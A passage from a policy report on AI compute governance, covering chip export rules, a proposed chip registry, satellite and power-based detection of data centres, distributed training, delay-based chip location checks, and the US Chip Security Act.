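The packaging route was also open to abuse, and BIS narrowed it in November 2026 in the same rule that set the data-centre threshold of 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the designer is in a place that needs a licence to receive American AI chips, and it adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects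 chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

*US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through South-East Asia* (Lee, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that the US closed the fast track to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Lee writes that the closure is affecting Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, which used the fast track to handle orders from foreign designers quickly.

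The tighter rule makes exporters rely less on a chip's technical description and more on knowing their customers. BIS expects foundries to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a front company that lists a false owner could still pass. The rule also doesn't help with SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no reason to screen Chinese customers for the US government.

### An international chip registry

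Sastry and colleagues discuss a more complete remedy, an international registry of AI chips. It would list each chip from the day it was made, along with every later owner. The registry would be a manageable size. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, while the United States alone has more than 280 million registered motor vehicles.

A registry would need an identifier that owners cannot easily copy or remove. A printed serial number is not enough, because someone could put a missing chip's label on a broken one. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is much harder to fake. Nvidia already puts one in each H100 so that customers can confirm the chip is genuine.

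Sellers and buyers would both have to report each transfer, so a sale reported by only one side would stand out. They would also have to report chips that failed or were scrapped. Otherwise an owner could claim that working chips had failed and sell them. Companies would probably resist because they treat sales volumes and customer lists as trade secrets, so the registry's operator would have to keep the entries confidential.

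Inspectors would then check the entries against the hardware. They need not visit every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that they find nothing wrong is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose 20,000 of 20 million chips have gone missing, enough for the example cluster. Then *f* is 0.001, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If 1% of the chips were missing, 300 checks would be enough. These figures assume that owners cannot borrow a replacement before the inspector arrives and, what is harder to achieve, that inspectors can enter any site in any country.

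These random checks cannot find chips that nobody registered. To find those, inspectors would have to count chips at the factories, where the memory and packaging totals would be most useful. The registry would also miss chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them, but this gap would shrink. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, total capacity would grow at a similar pace, and after three years the older chips would make up only about a sixteenth of it, even if none had worn out.

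### Will the supply stay concentrated?

Nvidia's lead is the least secure in the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. Google has begun supplying TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so more of them will pass between companies. A regulator who relied only on Nvidia's sales records would already miss about half of all AI chips.

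Google, Amazon and AMD use the same foundry as Nvidia (TSMC) and the same few memory makers, so more competition between designers adds companies to watch at the design stage but few more at later stages. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will spread production over more countries but leave it with one company. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which would strengthen an existing supplier.

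China is the exception. Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC can make without TSMC, and Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer, also uses SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, about 600,000 of them 910Cs. Together, the 800,000 chips have an estimated computing power equal to 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That is about 5% of the more than 10 million H100-equivalents that the designers in Epoch AI's data sold worldwide that year.

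The interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI prefers the detailed estimate by SemiAnalysis, but the investment firm Bernstein put the total at 700,000 chips, split evenly between the 910C and the weaker 910B. That equals only about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the US Commerce Department's much lower count would give less than half that. This part of the world's chip production is the least subject to American rules, and it is also among the hardest to count because the companies involved publish little.

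Using Cambricon's annual report, which gives firmer numbers, Epoch AI calculates that the company sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, up from 25,000 in 2024. Each chip has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the 2025 total equals about 29,000 H100s. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Huawei reportedly planned to double its output of 910Cs.

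Some of this production still depended on foreign parts. Huawei used logic dies from TSMC and imported memory until the United States tightened its controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls on memory took hold. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's estimated 910C output for 2024 and 2025 combined. Once the stockpile runs out, Chinese companies will have to make the memory themselves. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next generation of chips would use memory of its own design, but it has to produce that memory in large volumes to replace its imports.

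Huawei is already building large AI data centres with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A regulator would not have found it by checking TSMC's current order book or Nvidia's sales records.

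## Detecting data centres from outside

Where production and sales records are missing or false, an outsider has to look for the buildings. Detectability covers four questions: whether there is a large data centre at a given place, whether it holds AI chips, who owns the chips, and what they are computing. For big sites, satellite images and public records answer the first question well and usually support a good guess at the second. Identifying the owner requires documents, and outsiders can learn very little about what the chips are computing.

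### Electricity and heat

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but each chip's share of a DGX server's power is about 1.28 kilowatts, because the server also runs ordinary processors, memory and fans. In an efficient data centre, cooling and electrical losses add about a tenth, which makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. For a cluster of 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

About 117,000 American homes use that much on average. Many sites would need more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows 14% for networking and other equipment and, outside the largest cloud companies, 40% for cooling and power losses at peak. With those allowances, the same 100,000 chips need a power supply of about 200 MW.

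A fixed amount of compute becomes easier to hide as chips improve, because newer chips use less power to provide it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell servers draws roughly half as much power as H100 servers with the same computing speed.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove around the clock. At most AI data centres the cooling equipment is too big to fit indoors, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names it as a key reason outsiders can find these sites. Cooling units with large fans stand around the building or on its roof. Analysts also look for a row of diesel backup generators and for a substation, which connects the site to the high-voltage grid. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables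 are still visible. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely has all three.

Construction takes months or years, so an observer can often find a site before it holds any chips. Images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are free, frequent and sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. In the United States, builders also have to apply for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the air-quality permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name.

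These sources work best together. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings it found there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in another state, its researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

### From cooling fans to chip numbers

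Once it has found a site, Epoch AI estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. It does this from the type and size of the units and the number and diameter of their fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

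The overhead is a number above 1, because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW at the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute.

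The last step, estimating the number of chips from the building's power, depends on the type of chip. A building with 200 MW of IT power could hold about 138,000 H100s, since each takes about 1.45 kW including its share of the server and network. It could hold only 98,000 B200s, at about 2 kW each, but they would have as much computing power as about 225,000 H100s. Satellite images don't show which type is installed, so unless the owner has announced it, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying three months before the building opened.

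Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Epoch AI's results have been closer, at 77% to 118% of the reference values it could find, and it calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This test is a little generous, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference values.

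Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Other evidence helps catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave a total power of between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

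### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI estimates that its map of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The map leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, has more American sites than foreign ones, and is focused on the largest sites.

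The 46% is not a detection rate. Epoch AI has not finished searching, so nobody knows how much of the missing half it would find with more time or staff. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should do better. On the other hand, most of the sites on the map belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits, and success with those sites is weak evidence about sites whose owners want to hide them. The method is also hard for others to repeat exactly. As FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, Epoch AI publishes its energy calculations but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.)

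Even a well-documented site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and names Google as the owner of the chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as speculative. The user is harder to identify when the owner is a cloud provider, because contracts that assign a particular building to OpenAI or Anthropic are often secret.

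Heat gives some evidence about whether a site is in use. In December 2025 the British satellite company SatVu (2025), advertising its own product, released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show which cooling systems and electrical equipment were hot. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, but the image could not have shown that, because a hot cooling unit looks the same whatever the chips are computing.

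Electricity readings have a similar weakness. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough for coarse detection of big clusters, but notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He also notes that no published study gives its false-alarm rate. Training produces a rhythm in power use, because thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this rhythm at a facility's power meter, and tests it on simulated data. Using such a meter requires the cooperation of the operator or the utility, so this method is closer to an inspection than to observation from outside.

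### Underground, underwater and disguised sites

A government that wanted to hide 100,000 chips could put them in a mine. Satellite images would show digging and lorries but might not distinguish the project from ordinary mining, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that methods for finding underground construction may not show whether it is a data centre. The site would still have to release heat, and workers would still have to come and go, which might help inspectors detect it.

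*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a working underwater data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, but that satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying ships would probably reveal it during construction or maintenance. Repairs are the main obstacle. Parshall assumes about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or about 17 a day for 100,000 chips. Technicians can do that much more easily in a mine than on the seabed, so the underground site is the more practical threat.

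A data centre that generated its own power would not show up in a utility's records. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was building Colossus 2, it installed natural gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers could see the turbines and the finished batteries in public satellite images. A nuclear reactor would be harder to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. But a reactor gives off more heat than it produces in electricity, and the operator would have to hide that heat too.

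The simplest way to hide AI chips is to put them in a data centre used for something else. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. If an operator replaced some of the ordinary servers in such a building with AI chips, the outside might hardly change. However, AI chips need more power and cooling for their floor space than ordinary servers, and the extra equipment is usually visible from outside. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception, because each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Satellite images can help identify buildings like these for inspection, but someone has to go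 inside to confirm what they contain.

### A cluster that draws one megawatt

About 700 H100s draw 1 MW. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would need about 14 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 7 months at 8 bits. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take ten times as long, by which time the model would be badly out of date. An operator could thus use a cluster of this size to break some rules, but not to train a leading model.

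Satellite surveillance would probably miss a small data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at 10 MW, based mainly on one program that identifies data centres in images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below. The exact limit is uncertain because the test included so few small sites, but differences in cooling equipment help explain it. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

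The local electricity company has a much better chance of detecting a cluster. Parshall estimates that a typical feeder, the line from a substation to a neighbourhood, carries about 6 MW, so a 1 MW cluster would take about a sixth of it. The cluster would also draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas a typical business averages about half its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six usually averaged more than 90% of their monthly peak.

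Utilities already search for loads much smaller than data centres. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power on its lines with its customers' meter readings to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. An AI operator who paid the bill would leave no gap between the readings, so the utility would have to notice the data centre's steady load instead. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads, and an inspector would have to rule them out one by one.

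### The odds of finding a large secret project

The 10 MW limit applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They give no probability for either size. Production totals limit the size of any hidden cluster to about a million chips, the number they roughly estimate would still have no known owner after further tracing.

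Parshall gives figures for a narrower case, a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP inside the United States that has to finish within two years. Two years is the longest run worth starting if a treaty has slowed progress in chips and algorithms, because a developer who ran for longer would fall behind one who started later with better technology. At today's pace, the limit is about four and a half months. The run would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. To hide this power use, the operator would need to share an electricity meter with a factory that used at least five times as much. Only about fifty industrial sites in the country are big enough, mostly refineries, chemical plants, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit them all.

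This assumes that nobody has falsified the meter readings and that every site is connected to the grid. Both assumptions are reasonable when a private company is hiding a data centre from its own government, but not when a government is hiding one from its treaty partners. Foreign inspectors would have to rely on satellites and human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and available within a year. A project with thousands of builders and technicians has many people who might talk.

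### Training spread over many sites

All these methods work best on a cluster in one place. Developers build such clusters because chips in ordinary training pool their results after every batch of data, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. If developers could train over slow links, they could spread the chips across many small buildings, none of which would be detectable from space.

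DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes this possible. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then exchange and average their changes, and continue from the result. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reported a new version that needed a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that DiLoCo methods could in theory work with less than 100 megabits per second, which a home internet connection could provide.

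The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the largest ordinary runs in 2025. The technique worked well. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data, and the model, though trained on far less text, matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

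Slow links make training less efficient in several ways. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of many copies is usually worse than a single model trained on all the data. Compressing the updates loses a little information. Each site has to fit a whole copy of the model into the memory of its few chips, so the model is smaller than it should be for the amount of computation, and the developer must compensate with more training data. Rahman built a simulator of these losses and found that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over 100-megabit links costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. At 10 megabits the cost is about ninety times higher again.

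Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, have drafted a treaty that would require registering any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman estimates that sites below even that limit could together pass the EU threshold with hardware worth tens of millions of dollars, and California's with several billion. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, so the California estimate requires a lot of extrapolation.

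Passing a threshold is also easier than matching a leading model. By Rahman's adjustment for quality, the run that passed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for models that are slightly too small, but this one would be much too small. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for rules with low thresholds than for rules aimed at the frontier.

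An operator who divides a run among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Its flat load would reveal a small site on its own meter, so Parshall assumes the operator hides each site behind the meter of a larger business. The table gives the number of random inspections a year that the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Size of the secret run | Sites of 16 H100s | Sites of 128 H100s | Sites of 2,048 H100s |
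|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 | 8,239 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 | 1,627 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 | 181 | 77 |

Small runs are the hardest to find because they need few sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only 13 sites with 16 chips each, hidden among about 235,000 businesses that could host one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The formula for random checks on a chip registry can also be used to estimate how long inspectors would take to find a site. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 131 of the smallest sites, so each visit has about a 0.056% chance of finding one. At 2,649 visits a year, inspectors would have an even chance of finding a site in just under six months and a 77% chance within a year. The operator would gain little by hurrying, because finishing in half the time takes about twice as many sites, which doubles the chance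 that any one visit succeeds.

These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always recognises the hidden chips. If inspectors missed half of them, they would need about twice as many visits. In Parshall's worst case, where small sites are hidden inside much larger businesses, the number of visits rises to about 6,700 a year for 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for 10²⁵. No country yet has an inspectorate with the power to search hundreds of thousands of businesses for AI chips.

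Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, because the exchanges between sites are encrypted and small enough to blend in with other traffic. Limiting an unregistered cluster's memory would help more, since it forces the operator to train a smaller model or use more sites. In Parshall's calculation, a limit of 1,280 gigabytes raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for 10²⁶ FLOP from 131 to 298 and cuts the number of inspections to 1,172 a year. Rahman also recommends rewarding whistleblowers and, above all, tracking the chips themselves. Distributed training wastes computation, so the operator needs more chips than an ordinary data centre would and has to obtain all of them undetected.

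## Checking a chip's location and use

A regulator needs the owner's cooperation, a feature built into the chip, or both to find out whether a particular chip is still with the buyer named on its export licence, or whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' questions. A satellite image cannot show either.

### Inspecting the chips

An inspector inside a data centre can compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the export records. Because BIS has a small budget, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of this work, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. They also advise inspectors to check that the machines work. In one case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to stand in for machines they had already shipped to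 China.

Video inspections cost less, but an owner could show the auditor a computer-generated scene. The auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular server.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add little to the replacements data centres already make. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100s and H100s a year.

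But the burden depends on how much diversion BIS wants to catch. If a tenth of a buyer's 2,000 chips had gone missing, BIS would have to ask for about 30 chips, more than three times the normal number of replacements, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification needs far less labour. It uses the secret cryptographic key that Nvidia already puts in each H100. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it without learning the secret. A check has four steps:

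1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. The last step uses a simple formula:

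Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the landmark.

Export enforcement rarely needs that much precision. Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. The check would rule out China, although the chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

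Ordinary delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables take detours, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A signing time of 2 milliseconds adds 200 km to the maximum distance. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. The landmark can reduce the effect of these delays by repeating the test and keeping the fastest time.

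A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply then rises to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate the chip's position from such distances. Satellite navigation would be more precise in principle, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains.

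### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a regulator might be able to rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary". It shows that chips already on the market can be checked this way, but not how well the check would work against an owner who tried to cheat.

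*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of the timing on a rented cloud machine. The test compared round-trip times to the machine with its true location and 11 false ones in data centres around the world. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. With only one true location and 11 false ones, the test is too small to give a reliable error rate. One of the 169 servers that responded seemed impossibly fast because its registered location was wrong, which shows why landmarks need confirmed addresses.

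Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that locates chips by timing messages between them and Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald report that the software will first appear on Blackwell chips and will be optional for customers. It could help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would not turn it on. A regulator could rely on it only if the law made it compulsory and someone followed up on chips that did not report.

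Checking a chip's location costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about a dollar for each H100-equivalent sold in 2025.

### What a location check leaves open

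A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so the landmarks cannot be used to track it through ports and warehouses. According to Transformer, investigators have found that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A smuggled chip might never reply to a landmark. A missing reply would be suspicious if the regulator knew that the chip should have been running by then, but the chip could also be broken or in storage.

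The check also locates the key rather than the chip, so if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon itself and very difficult to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

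Owners could also interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies would enlarge the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, which would look suspicious. Unusually fast connections or a compromised landmark could do more damage by making a chip appear to be somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

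Better hardware would take longer than a firmware update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that new chips with stronger security would take at least two years. A separate secure processor attached to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. Installers would first have to find the chips, and an owner who was hiding them would not report them.

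Location checks don't have to reveal much about honest owners. They usually identify only the country and give no access to the data on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure device that reveals even less. It contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position, and reports only that it is in an allowed area. Even a chip's exact address would not identify someone using it remotely.

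### Telling training from inference

To learn what a chip is doing, a regulator can look at its power use, network traffic and performance counters, which are circuits that record how hard each part of the chip is working.

Power use mainly shows how much computation is possible. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model trained on A100 chips using about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Each A100 draws 400 watts at full load. With that much electricity, A100s could perform at most about 10²² operations a day, so they would need more than two and a half years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The same calculation works for any site with a trustworthy meter and a known type of chip.

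Network traffic is more informative. During training, chips across the whole cluster exchange results. When the cluster is used to answer questions, most of the traffic stays within each group of chips that holds one copy of the model, and only the questions and answers enter or leave the group.

Performance counters can also show differences in how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has to perform about 590 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy.

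When the chip generates text for one user, it performs only two operations with each 8-bit weight it fetches, so its arithmetic circuits run at about 0.3% of their peak. If it serves 100 users at once, it can use each fetched weight 100 times, which raises the rate to about a third of peak. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so memory limits it much less.

Low arithmetic use and busy memory therefore suggest that a chip is generating text. But a service with many users looks more like training, and reinforcement learning looks partly like inference because the model generates its own attempts. If developers use a larger share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, the counters alone will be less informative. A change in the model's weights is a surer sign of training, but an inspector could confirm it only with some access to the model.

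Ansari cites classifiers that combine signals such as power use, network traffic, memory traffic and the activity of the chips' cores. They identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using a dataset from the MIT Supercloud. These results apply when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads designed to look like something else, and their accuracy falls when a developer splits training between cloud providers.

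Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. Suppose a cloud provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that a regulator wants to know about, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so more than four out of five alarms would be false. The provider could rule out many of these by checking how many chips the customer had rented, so the classifier would be more useful for choosing which jobs to examine than for proving a violation.

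### Building a meter into the chip

An H100 already counts its floating-point operations. A regulator that could trust this count would no longer have to rely on the developer's estimate of utilisation. But Ansari points out that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. He considers them good enough for domestic rules when cloud providers cooperate, but weak against an owner who wants to cheat.

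Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked, and would need a valid licence to let the chip continue. Each circuit would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but all of them would be physically exposed on the chip's surface.

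In another design, FlexHEG, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of circuits, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Ansari adds that no published work has measured how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

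Either design could limit computation as well as measure it, for example by stopping a chip once it reached a set number of FLOP. But Ansari's review cites no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter. It gives an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips in use would have the feature.

The second part of that estimate may be too long. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months and every new chip had a meter, metered chips would provide three-quarters of the total after 18 months. However, Chinese chip designers would have to take part, and they would have little reason to without an international agreement.

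Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to resist every attack, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector could find, as with nuclear inspections. This kind of meter would make inspections more informative, but someone would still have to carry them out.

The table compares these methods as of December 2026.

| Method | What it can establish | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inspection | The listed chips are at the site | In use |
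| Random return requests | The selected chips are near the agreed place | Proposal |
| Delay-based location check | The chip's key is within a certain distance | Prototype on H100s; optional Nvidia software in development |
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | In use |
| Workload classifier | A job is probably AI training | Tested with cooperative operators |
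| Training detector at a power meter | A site's power use has the rhythm of training | Tested on simulated data |
| Existing performance counters | Operations, memory traffic and network traffic | Built into H100s, but not secure against the owner |
| Secure meter or guarantee processor | A trustworthy count of operations, or a limit on them | Proposal |

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some of these checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment over the dummy servers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

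Congress had not passed the Act by 9 December 2026, but the House's final version of the annual defence bill included it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The bill text released on 8 December includes "new requirements for businesses to track their chips" (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

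Lawmakers were still negotiating the wording in November. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version proposed for the defence bill in June, would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

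Instead of timed replies to a landmark, the Secretary could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The choice may vary by region and company. For example, an American cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while a local reseller's customers might have to run location software.

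The Secretary may also keep a record of each chip's location and user, which would provide much of the registry that random checks need. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this record is optional. Rehman also criticises the deadlines, which have doubled from the 180 days in the 2025 bill, and the word "periodic", because owners who know when an audit is coming can prepare for it. The committee's March text said that the final rule would include a duty to tell BIS when a chip failed its check, but the June text says only that it may.

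The June version of the Act does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside an approved area) or, as supporters point out, a kill switch. It does not ban kill switches either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. Supporters also say that a timed reply reveals nothing about the customer's data.

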